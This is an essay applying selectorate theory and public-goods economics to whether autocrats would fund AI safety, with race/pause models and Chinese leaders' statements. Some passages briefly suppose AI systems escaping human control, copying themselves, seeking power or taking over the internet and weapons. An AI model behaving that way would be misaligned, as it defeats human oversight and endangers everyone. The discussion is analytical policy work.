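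Spending levels fit the theory worse than the changes do. Colonial Hong Kong, whose governor answered to a handful of people, spent a larger share of GDP on all four services than Singapore, whose government needed the support of over a million voters, though many other things affect spending levels. Corruption ratings moved in similar ways in both places, although a larger W should have shifted Hong Kong's spending away from private goods. Those ratings begin only in 1995, so they allow little comparison. Wong warns that two cases are too few for a statistical test and that other causes remain possible.

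The developers' victory over the housing programme suggests that the identity of a ruler's supporters matters as well as their number. Selectorate theory assumes that members of the selectorate want the same things. Gallagher and Hanson consider this a basic mistake, because a small coalition of exporters may want ports, schools and healthy workers, while a small coalition of generals may want weapons and villas. They cite research that found both the best and the worst economic performance among authoritarian states.

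Hanson and Gallagher (2012), in *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance*, use East Asian history to challenge the theory. South Korea after 1961 and Taiwan after 1949 grew fast under narrow authoritarian coalitions that included private business or relied on it. North Korea kept pace with the South for some time, but its economy began a long decline in the late 1970s, and the officials in charge of central planning were also in charge of reforming it. China changed course in 1978 and Vietnam in 1986 without any change in the measured size of W or S, so size can't explain those shifts. But Hanson and Gallagher picked these cases because they seemed hard for the theory to explain, and some exceptions don't necessarily refute a theory about averages.

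They also object that the theory ties schools and clinics to political freedoms. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later added the threat of revolution to the model, but it still treats public goods as a single package. In the model, a ruler who builds clinics to calm the public must also allow meetings where people could plan a revolt, so a small-coalition ruler under threat does better to cut the whole package. In practice, autocrats often build the clinics and ban the meetings. This matters for AI because safety measures need not come with any political freedom.

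Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Throne*, tried to measure coalitions directly by surveying about 1,000 country experts on which social groups kept each regime in power, how large those groups were and where they lived. The data cover about 2,000 regimes in nearly 200 countries between 1789 and 2020. On average, autocracies have smaller and less varied coalitions than democracies. But coalition size differs widely among autocracies, and formal institutions explain only part of the difference, so estimates of W based on institutions contain considerable errors. Random errors would usually make the effect of W look weaker than it is. But estimates based on elections and party competition are likely to partly measure democracy instead of W, which could make the effect look stronger.

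The new data don't measure W directly, either, because Knutsen and colleagues count groups whose withdrawal would substantially raise the chance that the regime falls, whereas W is the smallest set of people a leader needs. So far, researchers have learned more from the data about regime survival than about public goods. Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026), in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival*, report that an otherwise average regime with one supporting group has about a 10 percent chance of breaking down in the next year, compared with less than 4 percent for one with ten or more groups. Regimes with larger coalitions last longer mainly because popular uprisings are less likely to topple them.

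This is compatible with the theory's claim that leaders last longest with a small coalition and a large selectorate, because a democracy can replace its leader every few years while the regime continues for centuries. But the finding does give an autocrat who fears an uprising a reason to consider people outside his inner circle. On public goods, Knutsen and colleagues describe a companion study which found that regimes supported by the urban working class expand welfare programmes more than others do, even for people outside that class. This is further evidence that a coalition's makeup matters.

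### Goods that nobody has measured

Any prediction about AI safety has to be based on goods that researchers have measured, and coalition size is not related to all of those goods in the same way. After Clarke and Stone's corrections, the link between coalition size and measles immunity held up, while the link with total government spending reversed. The average result across thirty goods is therefore a weak guide to AI safety. Most of the thirty also help people whom a government can identify, and help them fairly soon. Nobody can identify the catastrophe that a safety test prevented, whereas parents know that their child was vaccinated. Clean air is a somewhat closer comparison than schooling, because its benefit is also avoided harm.

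Suppose, though, that AI safety responds to coalition size as access to public services does in the study by Melnick and colleagues. A government with a W of 0.8 would then be 0.4 standard deviations ahead of one with a W of 0.4. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the government with the larger coalition would do better in about 61 of every 100 such pairs, compared with 50 if size made no difference. This is a reason to expect somewhat less from small-coalition rulers as a group, but a weak basis for predicting what any one of them will do. Since very few governments oversee the development of the most advanced AI, it makes more sense to study who supports each of those governments and what those supporters want.

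## Is reducing catastrophic AI risk a public good?

A ruler can keep the benefits of some AI safety measures for himself and his supporters. Selectorate theory predicts that small-coalition rulers will neglect the measures whose benefits they can't restrict this way.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people set for them. Once a laboratory publishes a method, any developer can use it without leaving less for others. People in every country are then less likely to suffer from a badly aligned system. A guarded data centre, by contrast, mainly protects the owner's models, and the owner decides who may use them.

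| Measure | Who benefits | Can the provider shut others out? | Who bears the cost | Type of good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published alignment research | Any developer, and everyone exposed to the resulting systems | No | Whoever funds the research | Global public good |
| Unpublished alignment research | The laboratory and its partners | Yes, until it leaks | The laboratory | Club good |
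| Secured data centre | Mainly the owner and chosen users | Yes | The owner | Private or club good |
| AI that obeys its owner | Mainly the owner | Yes | The owner | Private good |
| Extra defences for chosen hospitals and power stations | The districts they serve | Yes | The government | Club good |
| Not building or releasing an uncontrollable system | Everyone on earth | No | Whoever gives up the system | Global public good |

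These labels are approximate, because one measure can provide two goods. Guarding a data centre protects the owner's investment and also keeps dangerous models away from criminals who could use them against anyone. The owner has good reason to pay for enough security to protect the investment, but little reason to pay for more. Similarly, a dictator who makes sure that his AI obeys him reduces everyone's risk from loss of control, but he does not reduce the risk that he himself poses to them.

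Whether reducing the risk is a public good also depends on how a catastrophe would unfold. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by an uncontrollable system, from an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions until a further shock makes them collapse. Preventing a sudden takeover would protect everyone, but a ruler could shield his supporters from many smaller disruptions, such as cyberattacks and job losses, and leave everyone else exposed.

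### Where the label fits

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) consider how well AI safety fits that description. The report was written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and its co-authors include researchers at Chinese universities. They argue that companies and governments may spend too little on safety because each pays for its own measures while everyone benefits, and each can hope to benefit from what the others spend. A government may also fear that a rival will skip safety and put the money into offensive AI.

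Their most important qualification is that producing a public good may require resources that are not public goods. A low risk of catastrophe benefits everyone, but achieving it takes computing power and skilled researchers, which are scarce and can be withheld from others. Countries may also keep safety tools secret to preserve a technological lead, even though sharing them would make everyone safer.

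Much safety work also makes AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues think governments can clearly separate some of it, such as shutdown mechanisms and incident response plans, from capability research. Alignment research and reliability improvements are harder to separate. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it both safer and more useful. A ruler has more reason to fund research that improves his own systems, but less reason to publish it.

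Rivals sometimes share safety technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries would gain from avoiding an accident, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Bucknall and colleagues think that common safety protocols and methods of verifying what other countries do with AI may be similarly suitable for sharing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the more optimistic claim that competitors often lose little or nothing by sharing much of what safety researchers learn.

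Blomquist and colleagues also worry about the label's political effects. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that create most of the danger may feel less responsible for it. Companies may also do less safety research if others expect them to give away the results. The report proposes further research instead of specific policies, and its co-authors may not all agree with every point.

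The term "public good" can also be applied too broadly. One of the report's candidates for a public good is human agency, which includes freedom from automated oppression. Anomaly (2009), reviewing the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, warns against confusing outcomes that people everywhere want with outcomes that some moral theory recommends. Many rulers want automated surveillance, though hardly any want an AI that nobody can control, so "public good" describes protection from catastrophe better than it describes everything that people call AI safety.

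### How contributions add up

A ruler's incentive to contribute also depends on how his contribution combines with other people's. Economists traditionally treated public goods as *summation* goods, for which everyone's contributions add up, as cuts in greenhouse gas emissions do. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) analysed two alternatives. Only the largest contribution counts towards a *best-shot* good, as when one country deflects an asteroid and saves everyone. The smallest contribution sets the level of a *weakest-link* good, as when each farmer on a low-lying island maintains one stretch of the sea wall.

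Hirshleifer found that underprovision is worst for best-shot goods and mildest for weakest-link goods. A farmer who neglects his stretch of a flood wall floods his own land, but a country that leaves deflecting an asteroid to its neighbour may lose nothing. Harrison and Hirshleifer found the same pattern in experiments with people, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*.

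Safety research is largely a best-shot good. If one laboratory finds and publishes a reliable way to control very capable systems, nobody else has to discover it. Barrett argues in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that such a good will probably be supplied if one country's benefit exceeds the whole cost. He thinks polio vaccines met this condition in the United States, where a private charity funded research that the whole world later used. Blomquist and colleagues likewise think that great powers might supply some AI safety for their own sake.

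But Barrett counts the benefit to a whole country, and selectorate theory implies that a ruler counts only the benefit to his coalition. Suppose a breakthrough costs $1 billion and is worth $50 to each person. A country of 100 million people gains $5 billion, so paying is worthwhile even if no other country does. A leader with 40 million supporters counts $2 billion of that and pays, while a ruler with 1,000 supporters counts only $50,000 and waits for someone else to pay. His neglect does little harm if another government funds the research, because he can use the result, but others may be waiting too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that exploratory safety research is in short supply because it has large upfront costs and others capture much of the benefit.

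Deployment standards, which set the tests and safeguards a system needs before release, are closer to a weakest-link good. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download and alter it. The *Singapore Consensus* warns that the risks then spread across borders irreversibly, and says the best open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones.

The least careful developer can account for most, but not all, of the total risk. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a sixth has a 20 percent chance, and these risks are independent. The total risk is about 24 percent. Eliminating the five careful developers' risks would reduce it only to 20 percent, while halving the careless developer's risk would reduce it to about 14 percent.

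A ruler who could cause a catastrophe therefore can't rely on other governments' standards to protect him, which gives him some reason to be careful. But if small-coalition rulers are the least willing to pay for standards, their neglect does the most harm in this situation. Other governments also have less reason to keep high standards if a careless one will undo much of the benefit. This could change if a well-controlled AI could reliably stop an uncontrolled one, since one careful developer might then protect everyone.

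Barrett's account of smallpox shows that a weakest-link good can be underfunded even when its benefits far exceed its cost. Eradication needed about $100 million in outside aid and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, yet voluntary contributions were small and the campaign nearly failed. Barrett also expects countries facing bioterrorism to spend too little on preventing attacks and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. A ruler could reserve those vaccines for his supporters.

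Restraint in developing AI is closest to a summation good, because a developer that slows down removes only its own part of the danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories racing towards AI that surpasses human scientists. Gan assumes that a race at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that destroys everything all three have at stake. If a common rule holds them to the pace that is best for them jointly, the chance falls to 6 percent. If only one laboratory adopts that pace, the others slow down somewhat, but the chance falls only to 57 percent. In the model, the restrained laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize then drops from a third to about 1 percent.

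Free riding is only part of the problem in this model. To delay another month, a laboratory that counts only its own third of the danger would require three times the risk reduction that a common rule would. Competition for the prize raises this to 33 times what the common rule would require. The prize is excludable, since one laboratory's gain is another's loss. But Gan finds that if the race has a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, ignoring the danger to others explains slightly more of the added risk than the prize does.

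Gan's figures illustrate incentives and are not forecasts. The model covers companies, but governments competing for military or economic leadership face a similar choice. Barrett describes mutual restraint as a prisoners' dilemma in which all countries gain if all hold back, but each would prefer to be the only one that doesn't. Coalition size may matter less for restraint than for research, because even a government that cared equally about all its citizens might refuse to hold back alone.

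### The argument for neglect

When a ruler depends on a small coalition, nearly everyone who gains from a lower risk of catastrophe is outside it, including most of his subjects, billions of foreigners and people not yet born. He can disappoint them without losing office. His supporters also gain, but they can do so without paying anything if another government makes AI safer.

The benefit also comes late, perhaps after the ruler and his challenger are both dead, whereas the challenger can offer supporters contracts this year. And because nobody sees a catastrophe that a policy prevented, supporters can't easily tell whether the ruler's spending protected them or was wasted.

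The burden of reducing catastrophic AI risk falls on projects that enrich or arm the ruler's coalition. For example, generals may want autonomous weapons, the interior minister may want a surveillance system, and the ruler's cousin may own a data centre. A ruler who delays or restricts these projects takes away rewards he has already given his supporters, whereas one who builds a road spends money that could have gone to them.

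Supporters might object to a safety measure even if the catastrophe would kill them too. Suppose a six-month delay reduces everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in a thousand, and each person values that at $10,000. In a country of 100 million people, the delay is worth $1 trillion. If the ruler has 1,000 supporters and the delay costs them $1 billion in lost profits, each loses $1 million in return for $10,000 worth of safety, so they will prefer a ruler who refuses to delay. If the same loss were spread across 40 million supporters, each would lose $25 and support the delay.

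The result depends heavily on the size of the danger. If the delay cut the chance of death by ten percentage points, and people valued that larger cut proportionally, even the 1,000 supporters would break even. Rich supporters might also pay far more than $10,000 for the smaller reduction, and the ruler may have still more to lose. The argument that rulers will neglect the risk is strongest when the catastrophe seems unlikely or the safety measure would reduce its probability only slightly.

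### Which steps depend on non-excludability

The claim that most of the benefit goes to outsiders depends on safety being non-excludable. If a ruler could protect only his supporters, he could hand out protection as he hands out money and offices, and take it away from anyone who deserted him. Free riding on other governments also depends on safety being non-excludable. If the United States could deny other countries the benefits of its safety research, their rulers would have to fund their own research.

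Other steps in the argument would hold even if safety were excludable. A private bunker is useless until disaster strikes, and a guard who deters every thief appears to do nothing. Delayed or invisible benefits can therefore discourage a ruler from protecting even his own circle.

How much coalition members would lose from efforts to reduce AI risk depends on what they own and want. Landowners with no stake in AI would lose little if the ruler restricted it, but generals who rely on AI weapons would lose a lot. Those generals would still gladly fund tests to keep the weapons from firing on their own troops.

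## Would a ruler pay for AI safety because a catastrophe threatens him personally?

A ruler with a small coalition may not care whether the public is safe, but an AI catastrophe could end his rule and kill him too. The standard selectorate model leaves this possibility out. In the model, public goods make people somewhat better off each year, and a ruler who supplies very little of them still keeps his money and his office. A catastrophe that destroyed the regime would take away his money and his supporters' favours along with the public goods. A safety measure would therefore protect private goods as well as public ones, so the ruler would have a reason to pay for it even if nobody in his coalition asked him to.

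The economists Mancur Olson and Martin McGuire made a similar argument about ordinary government. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), Olson compared bandits who roam from village to village with a bandit who settles down. A roaming bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next one. A settled bandit who expects to tax the same villages for years gains more by leaving people enough to plant and trade, and by protecting them from other bandits. Olson called this stake in the prosperity of a whole society an *encompassing interest*. McGuire and Olson worked out its limits in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996). If an autocrat collects half of any rise in national income, he gains from spending another dollar on public goods only if it raises that income by more than two dollars.

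A catastrophe would leave nothing to tax, so on this reasoning the ruler who keeps the most has the most to lose.

### What a safer world is worth to him

The invented figures from the selectorate model allow a rough estimate of what each ruler would pay. The ruler with ten supporters kept about 73 percent of revenue each year, and the leader with 5,000 supporters kept about 2 percent. Suppose each expects ten more years in office and values each year equally, and a safety measure would cut the chance of an immediate catastrophe by one percentage point. The first ruler has about 7.3 years' worth of revenue at stake, so the measure is worth about 7 percent of one year's revenue to him. The second has about a fifth of a year's revenue at stake, so he would pay only about 0.2 percent of one year's revenue from his own rents.

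His coalition may demand much more, because its members would also lose the goods the government provides. The table uses the cost of those goods as their value.

| Value of a one-point cut, as a share of one year's revenue | Ruler with 10 supporters | Leader with 5,000 supporters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To the ruler, from the money he keeps | 7.25% | 0.19% |
| To his supporters, from public and private goods | 2.75% | 9.81% |
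| Total | 10% | 10% |

The totals are equal because every dollar of revenue goes either to the ruler or to goods his supporters enjoy. Counting only money, then, a small-coalition government has the same reason to prevent a catastrophe as a large-coalition one. But the small-coalition ruler holds most of the stake himself, so he can pay for safety out of money he was going to keep, without persuading anyone. The leader with 5,000 supporters has to fund almost all of it by cutting goods they are used to receiving.

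A ruler can use his own money to overcome his supporters' objections. In the earlier example, a six-month delay cut the chance of catastrophe by one in a thousand but lost 1,000 supporters a total of $1 billion in profits, so they preferred a ruler who refused it. Suppose the country's revenue is $1 trillion a year and the ruler keeps 14.6 percent of it, as the model's ruler with 1,000 supporters did. Ten years of that income is $1.46 trillion, and the delay is worth a thousandth of it to him, or $1.46 billion. He could repay his supporters in full and still gain $460 million. If the country's revenue were half as large, the delay would be worth only $730 million to him, and he would refuse it as they wished.

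The sum leaves out the value of people's lives, and including it changes the comparison a great deal. At the earlier price of $10,000 for each one-in-a-thousand cut in the chance of death, a one-percentage-point cut is worth $100,000 to each person, or $100 million to 1,000 supporters and $4 trillion to 40 million. A ruler may value his own life very highly, but to match a large electorate he would have to value it tens of millions of times as much as others value theirs. Most of the case for large coalitions therefore survives, provided voters see the danger and hold their leader accountable for it.

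The calculation also assumes that the ruler can buy a one-point cut in the risk. The leader of a country that builds advanced AI might be able to, but most rulers could spend their entire revenue and hardly change what American and Chinese laboratories do.

### When self-preservation is not enough

A ruler who wants to protect himself has to protect everyone only if he can't escape alone. In an engineered pandemic, he could retreat to a bunker with food, doctors and the first vaccines. He would lose much of his revenue, but he might keep his life and his army. A bunker would protect him far less from an uncontrolled AI system, which could take over the communications and weapons he relies on and would not die down on its own as an epidemic does. Self-preservation therefore gives him a stronger reason to prevent loss of control than to prevent biological misuse. Chinese experts make a similar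 argument about countries. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports their view that winning the AI race would not free the winner from the risks.

Timing matters as much as severity. If the catastrophe would strike at the end of the ruler's eighth year, he stands to lose only the last two years' rents, and the one-point cut is worth 1.5 percent of a year's revenue instead of 7. A ruler who expects to fall next year has almost no financial reason to pay. Olson's settled bandit likewise goes back to plunder when he doubts that he will last. Olson thought hereditary succession helped by giving a king reason to care about his son's revenue. With AI, the wait may be shorter than almost any ruler's planning horizon. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI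 development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, predicted in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down.

The ruler also has to believe that a safety measure would reduce the risk. If he thinks it would cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point instead of a whole point, he will pay a tenth as much for it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. Someone with that view could want strict supervision of AI and still see little reason to slow its development.

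I think the most serious difficulty is that a ruler can lose everything in several ways, and a catastrophe is rarely the most likely. Kiflemariam and Knutsen estimated that an otherwise average regime with one supporting group has about a 10 percent chance of breaking down in the next year. Suppose a breakdown would be as bad for the ruler as a catastrophe, and an AI surveillance system would halve the chance of a breakdown. The system would then be worth five times as much to him as a one-point cut in catastrophic risk. Even if it added two points to the risk of catastrophe, building it would still be in his interest. The public would also face that added risk, and may gain nothing from his longer rule.

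Other people's interests can also keep a ruler from paying for AI safety. Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast, in *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), criticised Olson for treating the state as a single actor, when a ruler depends on powerful people who can use force themselves. A ruler may be convinced of the danger, but his generals may care more about autonomous weapons than about how long he stays in office.

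### Would he stop racing?

The biggest sacrifice a country can make to reduce the danger is to hold back when a rival may not. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to work out when self-interest would lead a country to do so. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause in developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of the system and ruins both countries. A state that pauses takes every precaution and may still win, but its odds are worse against a rival that races.

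A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − A, where A is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. (Roussel and colleagues write W for this, but W here means the winning coalition.) A catastrophe is worth −C. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

C ≥ [A/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

Here s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control, which is 0.85, and L is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. B measures how much speed a racer gains over a pauser. It equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ stands for uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. If the rival races, the state needs a stronger reason to pause:

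C ≥ [sA/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

Suppose the rivals are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. The two thresholds are then about 1.6 and 8.9.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | What the two states do | Roussel and colleagues' name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1.6 | Both race | Preemption |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause if each trusts the other to, and otherwise both race | Trust |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Safe Harmony |

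States pause more readily when there is less to win. When the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the lower threshold drops from 1.6 to 0.8. More uncertainty about the technology has a similar effect, because a state that doubts it can win by sprinting has less reason to try. A large gap between the rivals leads to a fourth outcome, called Subversion. A state with a 90 percent chance of winning an even contest is afraid of ruining a victory it already expects, so it will pause once C reaches about 1, whatever its rival does. The rival can hope to win only by cutting corners, so it keeps racing until C reaches about 3.7.

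The players in this model are states, and replacing a state with its ruler changes C, because C depends on how much worse a catastrophe is than losing to the rival. When the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0 on the model's scale, so C is the gap between losing and catastrophe divided by the gap between winning and losing. An ordinary citizen might rate her country's victory at 100, life under a dominant rival at 80 and death at 0. Her C is 80/20, or 4, and she would want her government to pause if the rival did. A ruler who expects a victorious rival to overthrow him might rate victory at 100, defeat at 10 and death at 0. His C is 10/90, or about 0.1, so he would race even if the rival had paused.

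These ratings are invented, but they show how self-preservation can make a ruler more reckless than his people. He may fear an uncontrolled AI as much as anyone and still think it would be little worse for him than losing to a rival. If he expects to stay in office after a rival wins, he should instead be more cautious than his people, since he would have about as much to lose from a catastrophe as the citizen, plus his rents. So his choice depends on what he thinks the winner would do to him. An agreement that credibly left every government in place would make pausing more attractive to a threatened ruler, even if it did nothing to make AI safer.

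Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat nations as rational actors and the cost of catastrophe as known. They note that an American governing party is also trying to win the next election, which can favour short-term policies. A small-coalition ruler similarly has to keep his generals and officials from backing someone who promises to race.

They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see losing control of AI as dangerous. They cite open letters from researchers, polls in which most Americans worry about AI, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed in 2023, and the safety institutes that governments founded soon afterwards. Most of this evidence concerns democracies. A ruler who doesn't depend on voters can ignore polls, and a government can found an institute without slowing its AI development.

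### What Chinese leaders say

China is the main test, because its leaders depend on a small coalition and oversee advanced AI. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), given at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi said countries should ensure "that AI is always under human control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also wanted AI to advance "with both speed and stability". Xinhua, the state news agency, explained this balance two days later in *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary denying that making AI safe and controllable means putting shackles on its development. On 1 December, People's Daily's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) was still quoting Xi's words on risk and control.

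Xi described China as a provider of "international public goods relating to AI". The new goods he announced were 5,000 training places for developing countries, regional cooperation centres, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. These may improve China's relations with other countries and save lives in storms, but they do little to prevent a loss of control over AI.

The most detailed account of what worries Beijing came from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, in an essay of 13 September. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces the six risks he listed:

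- Hostile forces could use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict.
- AI makes it cheaper to find and exploit software flaws, which endangers China's critical infrastructure.
- Foreign spies can gather more secrets, and Chinese users leak data by using foreign AI products.
- Countries with a technological lead can use export controls and closed systems to hold others back.
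- Biased algorithms, misused data and unclear responsibility could unsettle society faster than the law can adapt.
- AI is changing warfare in favour of whoever has the better algorithms.

Chen put political security first and wrote that such propaganda directly threatens China's political system and ideology. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) adds that he worried a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. SCSP is an American think tank concerned with technological competition, so it is not a neutral observer of China, but its reading agrees with the list. The six risks do not include AI escaping human control. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) says Beijing's more immediate fear is that AI will help people tear society apart.

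The essay is good evidence that threats to the regime get a security minister's attention, but weaker evidence that self-preservation leads to protection against catastrophe. A minister whose job is to guard the regime would begin with propaganda and spies, and other Chinese officials have taken the risk of losing control of AI more seriously. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), an official framework from 2024 already considered the possibility that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control.

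China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists Chen's remedies as a national platform for monitoring risks, stronger security reviews, new laws, and more research on basic AI technology, including computing chips. They did not include slowing AI development. Most would strengthen the state, and the research would also help China compete.

### What they have been willing to give up

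On 12 September, the day before Chen's essay appeared, Amodei called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

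This refusal is only weak evidence that Chinese leaders don't fear losing control of AI. Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world, and he had asked the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Castillo and Chan report that he wanted those restrictions to preserve the American lead. A Chinese leader who was terrified of losing control of AI might still reject a slowdown on those terms, because it would leave him permanently behind. In the moratorium model, China is the laggard, and Amodei was asking it to pause while supporting restrictions that made it more likely to lose.

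President Trump, who needs tens of millions of votes, did not want to slow down either. He said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and before meeting Xi later that month he wrote that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was and that China felt the same. Coalition size can't explain this choice, because both leaders made it.

The two governments did agree on less demanding measures. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that they would hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and open a channel for communicating about incidents. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such a channel could help both leaders survive an accident without requiring either to give up models or chips or to delay AI work.

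China's domestic priorities also favour speed. A government programme aims to raise the adoption of AI agents and similar products above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. SCSP finds that the officials and scientists who study extreme risks have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. Chinese developers worry more about politically sensitive answers, which could end their business next month, than about a distant catastrophe. However, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for extreme risks without publishing the results, so China may be doing more safety work than outsiders can see.

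All this fits a leadership that will pay for monitoring, laws and talks but won't slow AI development. The simplest version of selectorate theory would predict less than this, since hardly anyone in a small coalition is likely to have demanded those measures. But a ruler who thought AI had a substantial chance of killing him within ten years, and that slowing down would help, would do much more. Either Chinese leaders think the danger is small or manageable, or they fear it less than falling behind, and their public statements don't show which.

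### Russia and the Gulf monarchies

In Russia's best-known statement on AI, Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever leads in the technology will rule the world. A ruler who believes that, and who expects no mercy from a rival who wins, resembles the ruler in the illustration who races at almost any risk. But one remark from 2017 is weak evidence of how Putin weighs the danger now.

In theory, the Gulf monarchs seem to have more reason to pay for AI safety. They keep a large share of oil revenue and expect their families to inherit it. They have also lived for decades under the protection of a stronger power, so they could probably keep their thrones if another country won the AI race. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both signed the Bletchley Declaration, with its warning about catastrophic harm, but signing required almost nothing of them. Both are also investing heavily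 in data centres. A better test would be whether either monarchy turned away a profitable data centre because the company that wanted it had poor safeguards.

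## Do autocrats prefer the kinds of AI safety that keep them in control?

A ruler who decides to pay for AI safety can still choose which kind. An emergency shutdown switch protects him and gives his opponents nothing. A law that lets engineers tell newspapers about a dangerous AI system might protect him too, but they could also use it to expose his ministries.

### Clinics without a free press

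Rulers face the same choice with ordinary public goods. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2005), in *Development and Democracy*, asked why decades of economic growth had not made China democratic. Growth brings an autocrat revenue and makes citizens more content, but it also endangers him by making his office more valuable to rivals and giving more people the time, education and money to take part in politics. Those people can remove him only if they can spread information, recruit members, choose leaders and agree on a plan, so he wants to make organizing difficult without making it difficult to run a business.

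Bueno de Mesquita and Downs argue that autocrats learned to do this by restricting only coordination goods, the ones that help citizens organise. They name four:

- political rights, such as free speech and peaceful protest
- wider human rights, such as freedom from arbitrary arrest and freedom to travel
- a free press
- access to higher education

An autocrat can supply primary schools, health care and public transport with little risk. Fidel Castro improved Cuba's health care and Kim Jong Il's government set out to raise literacy above 95 percent, but both kept coordination goods, such as a free press, scarce. They didn't do this to save money, since a free press costs a government far less than a transport system, and jamming a radio station costs more than leaving it alone.

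In data from about 150 countries between 1970 and 1999, allowing a free press and civil liberties reduced an autocratic government's chance of surviving another year by about 15 to 20 percent. Other public goods either improved its chances or made no difference. Autocrats also suppressed coordination goods such as these much more consistently than other public goods, and their economies could still grow, except at the highest levels of income.

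The essay reports these results without the underlying estimates, and the survival figure may partly reflect reverse causation. A government that is already losing power may have to tolerate a freer press, which would then appear to have caused a fall that was coming anyway. The finding that autocrats treat the two kinds of goods differently does not have this problem.

*The Logic of Political Survival* counted civil liberties, political rights, transparency and peace as "core public goods", and all of these except peace are largely coordination goods. Small-coalition rulers have a special reason to withhold coordination goods, which help their opponents, so the book's results for these goods probably exaggerate how far such rulers would neglect something that doesn't. Melnick and colleagues' estimates support this, since coalition size affected freedom of assembly much more than public services.

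### Suppress or appease

Rulers sometimes respond to unrest by giving people more. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, extended the selectorate model to explain when they do. The ruler now has to fend off a revolutionary as well as a rival within the elite. A citizen joins a revolt if

r(g) × [B − v(g)/(1 − δ)] > k

Here g is the amount of public goods the ruler supplies, and r(g) is the chance that a revolt succeeds. B is what a successful revolt would be worth to a citizen, v(g)/(1 − δ) is the value to her of the current ruler's public goods in this and every later period, and k is the cost of taking part. Supplying more public goods raises r(g), because people who can meet and publish can also organise. It also shrinks the amount in brackets, because a citizen who is already well served gains less from a new regime.

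Suppose a successful revolution would be worth 100 to her and taking part would cost her 10. With some invented success rates, the two effects combine like this:

| Value of the ruler's public goods | Chance that a revolt succeeds | Her gain if it succeeds | Expected gain | Does she revolt? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 5% | 80 | 4 | No |
| 50 | 30% | 50 | 15 | Yes |
| 90 | 60% | 10 | 6 | No |

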